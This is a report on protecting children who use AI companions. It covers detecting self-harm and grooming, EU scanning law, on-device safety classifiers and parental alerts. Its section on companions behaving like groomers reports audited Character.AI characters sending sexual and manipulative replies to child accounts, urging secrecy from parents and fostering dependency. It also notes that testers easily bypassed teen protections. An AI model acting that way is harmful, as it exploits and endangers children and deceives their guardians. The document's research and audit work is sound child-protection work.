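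A question also works as a second test. Suppose the provider asks all 11,335 users flagged in the earlier example, and 70% of those at risk answer yes, as do 2% of the others, who may be joking or have misunderstood. That leaves 945 correct alarms and about 200 false ones, so the PPV rises from 12% to about 83% without an employee reading anything. These response rates are invented, and teenagers may answer a chatbot differently from a doctor. In this example, the other 405 users at risk would say no or not answer, so the chatbot should stay cautious after a denial and keep offering help, which it can do without telling anyone or storing the answer.

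## How can grooming be detected, whether by a person or by the chatbot?

When a provider looks for self-harm risk, it judges what a child writes about herself. With grooming, it has to judge someone else's behaviour. A companion service can be involved in three ways:

- An adult grooms a child through direct messages on a service that also hosts companions. To notice, the provider has to analyse what two people write to each other, usually over many messages.
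- A child tells a companion about an adult who is grooming her somewhere else. The provider has only her account of it, and the chatbot has to recognise what she is describing.
- The companion itself produces sexual messages, encourages secrecy or turns the child against her family. The provider has to check its own product's replies.

A tool for one of these situations may be useless in the others. A check on the companion's replies can't detect grooming in a stranger's direct messages, and a classifier that looks for predators among human users may never run on the companion's replies.

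### Why single messages look harmless

Researchers often divide grooming into stages. The adult exchanges personal information with the child and builds trust, then introduces sexual topics, and eventually tries to arrange a meeting. *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (An, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the first stage mimics ordinary conversation. Someone who asks about a child's school, hobbies and family may be a cousin, a coach or another player in a game. A check of individual messages would either miss these questions or flag many friendly people.

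Grooming is easier to recognise in later messages, but by then the adult may have the child's trust. Research systems therefore assess the conversation after each message to determine whether to raise an alarm. Waiting provides more evidence but leaves the adult more time with the child.

### From finding predators afterwards to stopping them early

The best-known test of grooming detection was in 2012, when researchers tried to find sexual predators in a collection of chats for PAN, a series of text analysis competitions. The test set had about 155,000 conversations and more than 218,000 users, only 254 of them predators, according to *A Novel Way of Identifying Cyber Predators* (2017). Most entrants combined evidence about whole conversations with evidence about individual users.

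*Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks* (2020) reports that one detection system achieved an F-score of 87.3%. The F-score combines precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity). The article criticises the system's designers for assuming that all predators approach children in much the same way, because other research had identified three types.

These systems judged finished conversations. That may help the police, but it comes too late to protect the child in the chat. In 2021 Vogt, Leser and Akbik proposed a method for detecting grooming while a chat is still going on. It classifies a moving window of 50 messages and raises an alarm when enough of the last ten windows look like grooming.

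An and colleagues trained a newer system on chats in which researchers had labelled individual messages by grooming stage. The system evaluates each new message with the previous 50. Training rewarded it for raising an alarm early, but only at a message in which the adult was introducing sexual topics or seeking contact, and penalized it for raising an alarm at a harmless message.

In a test on 69 grooming chats and 11,733 ordinary ones, the new system had a recall of 98.3% and a precision of 47.5%, compared with 100% and 4.7% for the best version of the 2021 method. An alarm counted as correct only if it came at a risky message. The counts below are calculated from the published scores.

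| Result | 2021 method | 2025 method |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming chats that set off an alarm, out of 69 | 69 | 68 |
| Of those, alarms that came at a risky message | About 15 | 59 |
| Ordinary chats that set off a false alarm, out of 11,733 | About 252 | About 56 |

The older method caught every groomer partly because it readily flagged people in general. Nearly half of its alarms in grooming chats were on messages unrelated to grooming.

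On average, both methods raised the alarm within the first fifth of a grooming chat, which is about 400 messages in a chat of average length (2,050 messages). In 71% of cases, the new system's alarm came at a message from the stage in which the adult introduces sexual topics. That may be early enough to prevent a meeting, but it is too late to spare the child the first sexual messages.

False alarms would also be a bigger problem on a real service, where grooming is probably much rarer than in the test. Suppose that one chat in 10,000 involves grooming. With the new system's error rates, a provider that checked a million chats would get about 99 correct alarms and 4,800 false ones, so only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. The real share may be even lower, because the ordinary chats in the test averaged only 36 messages. The people who compiled them had split conversations at long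 pauses and changes of topic. A year-long conversation between two friends would give the system far more chances to raise a false alarm.

A provider could reasonably respond to an alarm about possible grooming by showing the child a private warning and a button to block the other person. It would need much stronger evidence before suspending an account or calling the police, because acting on a false alarm could mean accusing an innocent person of a serious crime.

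### How far decoy chats resemble real ones

Many of the grooming chats in this research come from Perverted Justice, an American volunteer group. *Toward Integrated Solutions* (2025), a review of grooming research, describes them as chats between predators and decoys, adults who posed as children to expose the predators. Only the predators' side of each chat is therefore real. A decoy who wants evidence has a reason to keep the conversation going, whereas a real child might hesitate, change the subject or block the adult. The chats also leave out adults who groom only children they already know.

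The records have other weaknesses. *Characterizing Pedophile Conversations on the Internet using Online Grooming* (2012) notes that nobody can verify whether the chats are complete, because the group doesn't release the original logs. The collection had reached about 500 chats by early 2010, so its slang is more than 15 years old.

An and colleagues explain that real grooming conversations are hard to obtain outside criminal investigations because several countries prohibit even possessing logs of sexual chats with minors. Their own training set contained only 77 grooming chats, which they consider too few to cover the ways grooming can develop. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025) suggests that large language models might need fewer labelled examples to detect harassment. This may not apply to grooming, because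 groomers try to seem kind, whereas harassment is often openly hostile. The published results therefore give little idea of how many real children a detection system would protect.

### The EU's exception for scanning private messages

In the EU, a service that scans direct messages for grooming needs an exception to the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications and has covered messaging apps since December 2020. A temporary regulation provided one in 2021, letting messaging services search voluntarily for child sexual abuse material and for solicitation of children, the criminal offence closest to grooming. The regulation lapsed on 3 April 2026 because lawmakers couldn't agree on an extension in time, according to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026).

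Governments adopted a replacement on 23 July (Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026)), and it applies until 3 April 2028. The Parliament had insisted on excluding messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied" (European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026)). WhatsApp and Signal therefore remain outside the exception (Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026)). The words "will be" also seem to rule out scanning a message on the sender's phone before the app encrypts it.

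CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection* describes the new regulation as restoring the legal basis for scanning. More precisely, it lifts the confidentiality rule but doesn't supply a legal ground under the GDPR, so a provider still has to find one. It also sets several conditions:

- The technology may detect patterns that point to abuse, but it must not be able to deduce the substance of the messages.
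- Grooming detection must rely on risk factors such as an age difference and the likely involvement of a child.
- A person must confirm a suspicion of grooming before the provider reports it.
- The provider must delete the data immediately if it finds nothing suspicious, and within 12 months at most if it does.
- It must publish its error rates every year.

The last condition could provide the evidence that decoy chats can't. But the first two are hard to reconcile with the detection methods in the research. A system that analyses 50 messages of context arguably does deduce their substance, and a language model that can explain its suspicions certainly does. Age difference helps only if the service knows both users' ages, and a groomer has good reason to lie about his, so weak age checks also make grooming harder to detect.

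### Does the exception cover a chat with a companion?

The exception probably doesn't cover conversations with a chatbot, because it applies to "interpersonal communications services". The European Union's *European Electronic Communications Code* (2018) explains that these services carry communications between a limited number of natural persons, and it excludes exchanges between machines. It doesn't mention conversations between a person and a machine.

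When Leila writes to her companion, the provider's own software receives and answers her message, and the provider doesn't carry it to anyone else. On one reading, the ePrivacy Directive's confidentiality rule therefore doesn't stop the provider from checking the conversation, so the provider needs no exception to the rule. A lawyer could still argue that companions are covered, because the code includes communications with a company if at least one side is a natural person.

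EU regulators have treated at least one chatbot as something other than a messaging service. Out-Law News' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* reports that the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act. That is a different law from the one restricting monitoring, so the designation doesn't settle whether chatbots count as messaging services under the monitoring law.

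If companions fall outside the confidentiality rule, the GDPR still applies to the provider's checks, but the exception's safeguards don't. For instance, the provider wouldn't have to publish its error rates. If the same app let Leila write to other users, the stricter rules would normally cover those messages, and probably also a group chat with two people and a companion.

### When the companion behaves like a groomer

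*Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) is the most detailed test of grooming by AI companions. ParentsTogether Action, an American parents' group, carried it out with Heat Initiative, a child safety organisation. Adult researchers created five Character.AI accounts for invented children aged 12 to 15. They registered every account to a minor and told each character the child's age.

The researchers chose 50 characters that might appeal to these children, talked to each for 15 minutes and continued with the 26 that were more active. In about 50 hours, they recorded 669 harmful replies. They classified 296 of these as grooming or sexual exploitation, or about six an hour, and another 173 as emotional manipulation. All the grooming came from characters with adult personas. Several told the child accounts to hide the relationship from their parents.

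These figures don't show how often an ordinary child would have the same experience, because the researchers dropped the less engaging characters, sometimes raised sensitive topics themselves, and didn't report what share of all replies was harmful. But they published the transcripts, so others can check their judgements. And a provider that knows a user is 12 can't excuse a sexual reply by saying that the user raised the subject.

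Character.AI announced new protections for teenagers in December 2024, including limits on what its characters could produce. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* found that testers could easily get around the service's teen protections. The company later banned open-ended chats for under-18s, but the ban protects only the children it can identify as minors.

A later test by SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC compared three services using profiles of vulnerable users. Character.AI still allowed deception and sexualised content without protections. Replika had strong safeguards but encouraged dependency. Snapchat's My AI limited some features for young people but raised concerns. A provider can therefore block sexual content and still encourage a child to rely too much on its product.

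*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading language models on 500 prompts, some representing children in difficulty and others representing people trying to exploit a child. The share of prompts that received unacceptable replies ranged from 2% to 58% across the models. The prompts were synthetic and the test didn't use companion characters, so it can't replace an audit with child accounts. It also didn't penalise unnecessary refusals, so a model could score well by refusing too much. Still, the gap between the best and worst models suggests that developers can prevent many of these failures.

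Testers who audit AI companions using child accounts may face legal risk. In written answers published by the US Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), Common Sense Media said that companies' terms of use could be read as banning test accounts that pose as teenagers. Even without suing, a company could close the accounts halfway through a test. Lawmakers who want independent evidence about companions could protect researchers who use such accounts responsibly.

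### Checking the companion's replies

Checking the chatbot's output suits this situation because the aim is to judge the chatbot's conduct. The provider generates every reply and can screen it before the child sees it, without having to work out whether the child is lonely, trusting or afraid. A false alarm is also much less serious than one about human grooming, because the chatbot writes a different reply and nobody is accused.

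The check still needs some context, because a reply that encourages a child to keep something private could be about a surprise party or about a sexual role play that began ten minutes earlier. The provider can use the current conversation to tell the difference and store nothing afterwards.

A provider can also track characters instead of children. When ParentsTogether Action's researchers created and published a character, it became available immediately, apparently without a safety review. Once characters are public, the provider could count how often each one's replies fail the check across all users, and withdraw the worst. It wouldn't need to record which children had talked to them.

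Some rules can also apply to every account, which protects children the provider mistakes for adults. Adults may reasonably want romantic conversation, but few lose anything of value if a companion can't encourage them to cut off their families. The check must be precise enough to let through factual answers about puberty, contraception or abuse, or it will block help that some children are looking for.

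Output checks can also help against adults who misuse chatbots. Eight of the twelve risk types in Krishna-Kumar and colleagues' test involve users who want help manipulating, deceiving or exploiting a child. ParentsTogether Action also found Character.AI characters that posed as young children, and warned that predators could use such characters to practise.

### When a child tells the companion about an adult

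If Leila writes that a man is pressuring her for sexual pictures, a message check can recognise the danger. But she may not see the danger, and may describe him as a boyfriend who understands her. The chatbot can't read his messages, but it can ask an open question about how they met or how he makes her feel, and explain why such behaviour from an adult is worrying.

Krishna-Kumar and colleagues count a reply as acceptable if it recognises the risk, doesn't make it worse and directs the child to other help where needed. That standard wasn't written specifically for disclosures of abuse. Child protection guidance for adults adds detail, and much of it suits a chatbot. The reply should take the child seriously and tell her the abuse isn't her fault. It shouldn't promise secrecy or press her for details, because leading questions can damage a later police interview. It can suggest keeping the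 messages as evidence and talking to a trusted adult or a child helpline. It shouldn't assume the trusted adult is a parent, because a parent may be the abuser.

Whether the provider must also report the case depends on the country. US federal law requires online providers to report apparent enticement of a child to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they actually know of it, but doesn't require them to search for it. India's general duty to report sexual offences against children could apply. In the EU, a provider that uses the scanning exception must report every verified suspicion without delay, but that rule probably doesn't cover chats with a companion. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell the authorities about suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety, but it is unclear whether every chatbot counts as a hosting service.

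The law may not treat a company as knowing what only its software has processed, as with a child's stated age. The company could send apparent disclosures to a trained reviewer, as the EU exception requires for suspected grooming in direct messages. The reviewer would need to read only the relevant part of the conversation. Before the child gives more details, the chatbot should tell her that the company may have to report what she says, so that she doesn't first learn about a report from a police officer.

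## Can the safety checks run on the child's own device?

The checks for self-harm and grooming described so far usually run on the provider's computers. A phone can run some of them without sending what a child types or sees to anyone. Phones already check pictures for nudity this way, and some models that screen text are small enough to run on a phone. But most companions' replies are generated on a server, so the provider receives the child's messages even if the phone checks them first. A local check can then keep an extra copy or a risk label out of the provider's records, but it can't hide the conversation from the provider.

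### One message on Leila's phone

An on-device classifier is a small model that an app or operating system runs on the phone itself. Suppose Leila types "I don't want to be here any more" to her AI companion and presses send.

1. The app passes the sentence, perhaps with the last few messages, to the classifier.
2. The classifier returns a score, say 0.83 for self-harm risk.
3. The app compares the score with a threshold that the provider chose in advance.
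4. Because the score is above the threshold, the app shows Leila a crisis line and offers to connect her. It then erases the score.
5. The app sends the provider either nothing or a yes/no flag.

If the app sends a flag linked to Leila's account, the provider learns that she may be suicidal. That is health data under EU law, even if the flag is a single bit. If the provider only needs to count crisis referrals for the yearly total California requires, the app could report each referral without identifying the account.

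### What the provider receives anyway

Leila's sentence also goes to the server for a reply, and the provider could run its own classifier there at any time, including on old messages if it keeps them. The local check still has real benefits, though smaller ones than the term "on-device" suggests. The provider doesn't have to create a risk label, and no separate safety system or contractor needs a copy of the text.

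Local checks protect children's privacy more when the provider wouldn't otherwise receive the data, such as a picture in an end-to-end encrypted message or a face in front of the camera during an age check.

Safety checks on the phone would also protect more if the companion itself ran there. *Nexus* (2026) tested chat models on a phone and found that they gave nearly the same answers as on a server, with 70 test items correct on the phone and 73 on the server. But the models generated text more slowly as the phone warmed up and the conversation grew, which is a drawback for a companion whose users may continue one conversation for months. Memory was the tighter limit. With other apps open, a phone with 8 GB had only 2.7 to 2.9 GB free, so the software would not load a model that needed about 2.5 GB plus a safety margin. The companion and its safety classifier would have to share that space.

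If the companion ran on Leila's phone, her history could stay there too. The software could connect tonight's remark about the headphones with what she wrote three weeks ago without any company holding the record. But anyone who unlocked the phone might find the record, including a parent she is afraid of. The provider's staff also couldn't review an alarm unless the phone sent them part of the conversation.

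### How small can a safety model be?

Meta published a safety model for phones in 2024. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers shrank it from 2.8 GB to 440 MB. They removed some of its layers, rounded most of its numbers to 4 bits, and cut its possible outputs to the 20 pieces of text it needs, such as "safe", "unsafe" and the number of a hazard category. They then trained it to imitate a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). On a Motorola phone, it began to answer within 2.5 seconds.

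The small model's F-score in English was 90.4%, compared with 93.9% for the large one. Its false alarm rate was 8.4%, about double the large model's 4.0%. At that rate, a teenager who sent 50 harmless messages in an evening would set off about four false alarms, although ordinary chat is probably easier to judge than a test set built around hazards. The small model did worse in Hindi, where its F-score was 78.2% and the large model's was 87.1%.

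Newer designs lose less accuracy. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier with 0.3 billion parameters that reads the text once and scores all the categories together, instead of writing out a verdict piece by piece. The classifier averaged 87.7% on five tests of harmful requests, compared with 89.4% for the best of the larger models, which has 7 billion parameters.

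*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports a check that takes 8 milliseconds and 1 GB of memory, but it ran on an Nvidia data-centre processor, so the result doesn't show how well it would run on a phone. *MobileGrail* (2026) tested its models on Android hardware. They check the screens that an AI agent sees while operating a phone, and each check took about five seconds, roughly as long as sending the same task to a cloud model. Text alone should be quicker to check than screenshots.

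| Model | What it checks | Size | Delay on a phone | Score, and larger models' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 | Messages and replies, for general hazards | 440 MB | Up to 2.5 s before the answer starts | F-score 90.4%; larger model 93.9% |
| GLiGuard | Messages and replies, for general hazards | 0.3 billion parameters | Not measured | F-score 87.7% on messages; best larger model 89.4% |
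| Menta | Reddit posts, for suicidal thoughts | 2.33 GB | About 5 s per post | Accuracy 60%; larger models 68% and 72% |

### Can a phone recognise suicidal thoughts or grooming?

The first two models in the table look for many kinds of harmful content, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they detect children in distress. The third, Menta, is more relevant and did much worse. In *Menta*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to detect stress, depression and suicide risk in Reddit posts, and ran it on an iPhone 15 Pro Max. It matched or beat two larger models at detecting stress and depression.

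Menta correctly judged whether a post expressed suicidal thoughts about 60% of the time. Roughly half the posts did, so guessing would have scored about 50%. In a second test, which asked whether a user's collected posts showed any sign of suicide risk, Menta was right only 51% of the time, compared with 73% and 87% for the larger models. About 78% of the users did show signs, so a program that always answered "yes" would have beaten Menta and one of the larger models. The phone also took about 28 seconds to process each of these longer texts. The researchers think that suicidal language is subtler than the language of stress and depends more on context, which small models handle badly.

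*Beyond Scale* (2025) is more optimistic about small models, describing them as comparable to GPT-4 in understanding mental health. It tested models with no training for the task, whereas the larger models that beat Menta had been trained on the same data as Menta. Small models have also improved since 2025. But neither study used conversations between children and companions, so a provider would have to test a small model on those before relying on a phone to detect a child at risk.

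A classifier that scores better on the usual tests might still miss indirect disclosures. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) gives the example of a child who asks for help with volcano homework and mentions that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes. The paper argues that safety categories define harm almost entirely by what the chatbot produces. The child's message contains no forbidden content, so a classifier trained on those categories has nothing to flag, wherever it runs.

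*Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators* (Chehbouni, De Cock and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for detecting grooming in which each phone would analyse its owner's chats. A language model turns each stretch of messages into a list of 768 numbers, which a simple classifier scores. The system uses the 2021 method by Vogt, Leser and Akbik to decide when to warn. With the false alarm rate set at 1%, it caught 78% of the grooming chats in the test, compared with 83% for a version trained centrally.

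The grooming chats again came from decoys, so real children may be harder to protect. If one chat in 10,000 involved grooming, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be correct. That accuracy might still be enough for a private warning on the child's screen, since only about one harmless chat in 100 would trigger it.

### Checks that phones already run

The best-known deployed check is Apple's Communication Safety. Apple says a model on the child's device looks for nudity in photos and videos the child receives or tries to send. The feature blurs the picture, tells the child they don't have to look, and offers to message a trusted adult. The check itself sends Apple neither the picture nor any sign that the model found something. It is on by default for under-18s in most places, and children under 13 need a parent's passcode to see the picture if the family has set one. In iOS 27, Apple extended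 the check to gore and violence and added an option for the child to report a sender. Apple receives the picture only if the child chooses to report it.

Apple lets other developers use its nudity detector in their apps, so a companion that lets users exchange pictures could include it. Google's version for Android, SafetyCore, also classifies images without sending data to the company, and in September Google was preparing to let more apps use it when someone picks a photo to share, according to *More Android apps could soon save you from sending accidental nudes* (Siddiqui, 2026).

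Some facial age checks also run on the device and send only the result. The provider then has no selfie to leak, but the checks still make errors around the age of 18.

None of these deployed checks analyzes what a child writes. Nudity is also easier to define than despair, and blurring a picture by mistake does little harm.

### Protecting what leaves the phone

Federated learning lets a provider train a classifier on children's messages without collecting them. The server sends the current model to many phones, each phone adjusts it using the messages stored there, and the phones send back only the adjustments, which the server averages. The messages stay put, but someone can sometimes reconstruct parts of them from the adjustments or from the finished model. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise. If *x* and *x′* are two sets of training data that differ only in one child's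 messages, the training process *M* must satisfy

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

for every set *S* of possible results. With *ε* = 1, one child's messages can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the tiny allowance *δ*. Chehbouni and colleagues found that the F-score fell only from 82% to 81% when the server added the noise, but then the server sees each phone's adjustments first. When the phones added it to the representations of the messages, the score fell to 73%. The method also needs someone to label the grooming chats, and a child who trusts the groomer is unlikely to do it.

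With confidential computing, the text still goes to a server, but it is processed in a sealed-off part of the machine. The processor keeps the data encrypted in memory so that the provider's staff and other programs can't read them. Before sending anything, the phone checks a statement, signed by the hardware, that identifies the software inside. If the software isn't an approved version, the phone sends nothing. A provider could run a large, accurate classifier this way and release only the advice for the child. The provider could still see who connected, when, and how much they sent. Researchers have also extracted secrets from such processors, especially with physical access to the machine. Most importantly, the hardware only guarantees which program is running, and doesn't stop that program from sending a risk score to the company.

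### Is a local check still monitoring or profiling?

In the EU, moving the check to the phone doesn't stop it from being profiling, because the GDPR's definition doesn't depend on where the processing happens. A provider that never sees the result can still be responsible for the processing if it helps decide why and how it takes place. In a 2018 case about notes that Jehovah's Witnesses took while preaching door to door, the Court of Justice held that the religious community could share responsibility for the notes without having access to them.

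How that applies to a local classifier is debatable. A provider very probably decides why and how personal data is processed if it builds the check into its companion, chooses the categories and sets the threshold. A developer has a good case that it doesn't decide this if a family chooses to run its separate tool and the developer receives nothing from it. The family's own use would usually fall under the GDPR's exception for household activities.

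Sending a flag from the device may also require consent. The ePrivacy Directive generally requires consent before anyone gains access to information on a user's device, unless the access is strictly necessary for a service the user asked for. The European Data Protection Board reads this rule as covering results that software computes on the device and then sends out. On that reading, the rule doesn't cover a check that sends nothing.

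A local check can also make it harder to show that a server check is necessary, since the local one is less intrusive. For now, providers can cite Menta's results to justify server checks, at least for suicide risk, but their case is weaker for pictures.

India's Act doesn't mention where processing happens either, so a provider can't assume that software on Leila's phone falls outside the monitoring ban. The provider could argue that it hasn't monitored a child if neither it nor anyone else learns anything about her. But its software would still observe her behaviour over time, and the Act has no exception for results that stay on the phone. The provider's argument is strongest if the software retains nothing after checking each message. The Act excludes processing by an individual for personal or domestic purposes, which may cover a tool that a family runs for itself, but nobody has ruled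 on this or on the provider's argument.

### Could someone widen the check later?

Civil liberties groups object that once every phone contains a scanner, a government or company can expand what it detects. The software already has access to private pictures or messages, so adding a category of content takes only an update.

Apple's feature shows that such checks do expand. Under the original plan, parents would have had to switch it on (MacRumors, 2021). It now covers many more apps, is on by default, and detects violence as well as nudity. In June 2026, the UK government said it wanted nudity blocked across the whole device by default. Adults could turn the block off only by proving their age. On 8 September, the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, promised legislation because Apple's and Google's voluntary changes fell short (*Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*). Privacy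 experts warned that this would mean scanning on the device, according to *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The government has a serious reason for favouring device controls. Nandy cited an Internet Watch Foundation estimate that children themselves produced 91% of the images, often because someone had groomed or coerced them. The National Crime Agency supports device controls because they could prevent abuse before anyone creates or shares a picture, whereas a check on a server comes too late to do so.

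Defenders of local checks reply that a check that reports to nobody is fundamentally different from surveillance. Apple's history supports this distinction. In 2021 the company also planned to search for known abuse images and report matches, but it abandoned that plan in December 2022 after heavy criticism. It kept the nudity warning, which by then did not notify parents or anyone else, as MacRumors' *Apple Expanding iPhone's Communication Safety Feature to More Countries* (2023) explained.

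The reply is convincing about privacy as long as the check reports nothing to anyone, but a setting can change that. Under the 2021 plan, parents could have chosen to receive a notification when a child under 13 viewed a flagged picture. A mandatory block also restricts what people can see or send, even if it reports nothing. A law that requires local checks could meet part of the objection by forbidding the software to send results, listing what it may look for, and letting outside researchers inspect it. Legislators could still amend that law, but they would have to do so in public.

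### When the user controls the phone

Whoever controls a device can usually get around a check that runs on it by changing a setting, using modified software or opening the companion in a browser. So the provider can't trust a "no risk" or "adult" flag from a phone as much as a result from its own server. The provider could require proof that the phone is running approved software, but that would shut out some honest users, as with age credentials.

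The risk that a child will remove the check matters less when the check exists to help that child. Leila gains little by removing software that offers her a crisis line without alerting anyone. A teenager who wants sexual role play has a strong reason to remove a filter, so the provider should also screen the companion's replies on the server if it generates them there. This second check isn't available for a companion that runs entirely on the phone.

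## What should parents see, and when should they be alerted?

If a warning appears only on Leila's phone, nobody else learns that she is in danger. Her mother could sit with her tonight, lock away the medicine and drive her to a hospital, but only if she knows. ChatGPT and Meta AI now alert parents in such cases without showing them the conversation. This compromise is sensible in principle, but the alerts don't arrive reliably, probably few families have set them up, and some children are in danger from the parent who would receive the alert.

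### What the companies offer

A parent and a teenager must link their accounts to use ChatGPT's parental controls, and either can send the invitation. The parent can then block ChatGPT during set hours and switch off voice, image generation and saved memories, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. The parent can also stop OpenAI from using the teenager's conversations to improve its models, which it does by default. ChatGPT reminds teenagers to take a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026).

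Parents can't read their child's conversations. OpenAI alerts them if trained reviewers find a serious self-harm concern or signs of disordered eating, or if it permanently closes the child's account over conversations about violence. OpenAI added the violence alerts in July 2026 and intends them to exclude fiction, gaming and general anger, according to *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar*, the Swedish edition of its announcement.

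Meta shows parents more from day to day. Those who supervise a teenager on Instagram or Messenger can see up to ten topics that the teenager raised with Meta AI in the past week, according to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*. The teenager sees the same list. The labels are vague. "Health and Well-being" could mean a sore ankle or drug use, and "Relationships" covers friendships, parenting and self-identity. MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta extended supervision to its separate Meta AI app in October.

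Meta started sending parents crisis alerts in July in four countries. A person reviews every chat that the software flags, and Meta alerts the parent even if the teenager's intent is ambiguous (Meta, *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress*, 2026). The alert leaves out the teenager's exact words, according to The Next Web (2026).

Character.AI has no comparable alert. According to a copy of the company's help page at k-ID, which handles support for the feature, a teenager can invite a "trusted adult", who must prove they are an adult and then sees only when and for how long the teenager uses the app. The adult can't set a time limit. A copy of the company's Safety Center at ConductAtlas, probably from another date, describes a version in which the weekly report also names the teenager's top characters and a parent must approve a request to stop it. Characters' names can reveal much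 more than a topic label. For example, the report could out a boy whose top character is a boyfriend.

These reports cover less than they used to because Character.AI has not offered open-ended chats to under-18s since 25 November 2025, as Australia's eSafety Commissioner notes. They may change again under the buyer chosen at the bankruptcy auction. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company's chief executive described the new owner as committed to upholding its safety standards, but the sale leaves out minors' accounts, so families would presumably have to link again.

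Google opened its Gemini chatbot to children under 13 in 2025 through Family Link, its parental control service. Parents can switch Gemini off, and Google notifies them when the child first uses it. Google didn't announce a crisis alert at that launch.

| Service | What a parent sees | Who reviews a crisis alert | Is the teenager told of the alert? | Can the teenager unlink? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
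| ChatGPT | Settings; alerts without transcripts | Trained reviewers | OpenAI's instructions don't say | Yes, and OpenAI tells the parent |
| Meta AI | Up to ten topics a week; time spent; alerts without exact words | A person checks every flagged chat | Meta's announcement doesn't say | Yes, and Instagram tells the parent |
| Character.AI | Screen time | No alerts | No alerts | Yes, and the adult is told |
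| Gemini, under 13 | Notice of first use | No alerts at launch | No alerts at launch | No |

The right to unlink protects older teenagers less than it seems to, because unlinking sends the parent a notice. A girl who unlinks her account to get away from a controlling father alerts him by doing so.

### Do the alerts arrive?

In October 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Harm (until this year the Center for Countering Digital Hate) linked a parent's ChatGPT account to a supposed 13-year-old's account in each of the US, the UK, Ireland and Canada. The researchers put the same 30 questions to each teen account, a third of them about suicide and self-harm. The British and Irish parent accounts received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions on that subject. The American and Canadian parent accounts had still received nothing at least five days after testing ended, according to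 Brinsa in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*.

OpenAI says that alerts may not work for a few hours after linking, but the researchers had waited at least a day. Four pairs are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that two parents can get different results when their children ask the same opening questions.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports a worse result. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent account received an alert. Alerts came only on older accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) notes that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its account-linking process. Two alerts for 450 prompts isn't a detection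 rate either, since many prompts may not have warranted an alert and a single alert can cover a whole conversation. The lack of alerts on the newly linked accounts is harder to explain, because the testers discussed these risks explicitly on them.

Parents therefore shouldn't take the absence of alerts as reassurance. OpenAI warns that the notifications aren't real-time monitoring and may miss concerns, but a parent who has linked an account "for safety" may well expect more.

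### How many families turn the controls on?

The companies haven't published figures on how many families use parental supervision for their chatbots, but few use it on social media. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on at the end of 2022. Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told the US Senate in January 2024 that about 400,000 of the roughly 20 million American teenagers on Snapchat, or about 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's.

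Low uptake limits how many children even a good alert system can help. If one teenager in ten has a parent linked to their account, and alerts reach those parents in half of the serious cases, then alerts cover 5% of the children in danger. The share could be even lower, because families who link accounts are probably the ones who already talk to each other.

Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, made this objection to Meta's earlier alerts about Instagram searches. He told Fortune (2026) that Meta was "shifting the burden to parents" and that children deserve protection whether or not their parents have enrolled. ChatGPT's teen settings partly meet his objection because they apply without a linked parent, but its alerts require one.

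### Why a parent's consent doesn't settle the matter

Consent can make it lawful to process a child's data, but not for every purpose. In India, the ban on behavioural monitoring is a separate rule that parents can't waive. Meta plans to offer its crisis alerts worldwide by the end of 2026. From May 2027, Meta may have to explain to Indian regulators why a rolling weekly summary of the topics a child discusses isn't tracking, even if a parent asked for it.

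Elsewhere, parental consent is only as reliable as the provider's knowledge of who the adult is. When reporters at Futurism tested an earlier version of Character.AI's parental reports, they approved their own fake teenager's request by email. One click on "Agree" confirmed that they were the parent. To get the reports, a parent also had to accept terms, with the same click, that let the company collect the child's conversations and use them to train AI. OpenAI's instructions for linking accounts don't mention any proof of parenthood.

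Stricter methods have the same problem. American rules for under-13s let companies check a payment card or an identity document, which is good evidence that someone is an adult but weak evidence that they are the child's parent. In *Parental Consent is a Conundrum for Online Child Safety*, Kakkar, Mohan and Dash (2025) criticised India's draft Rules for requiring proof that the consenting person was an adult without saying how to check their relationship to the child. The final Rules kept that approach, so a child's adult cousin could pass the check.

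Kakkar and colleagues also doubt that many parents can give informed consent. They cite a 2022 report that found only 38% of Indian households were digitally literate, and point out that children often introduce their parents to the internet. Because families share devices, the person who clicks "agree" may be the child. They also warn that parental supervision can turn into surveillance, especially of girls, who already have less access to digital services than boys.

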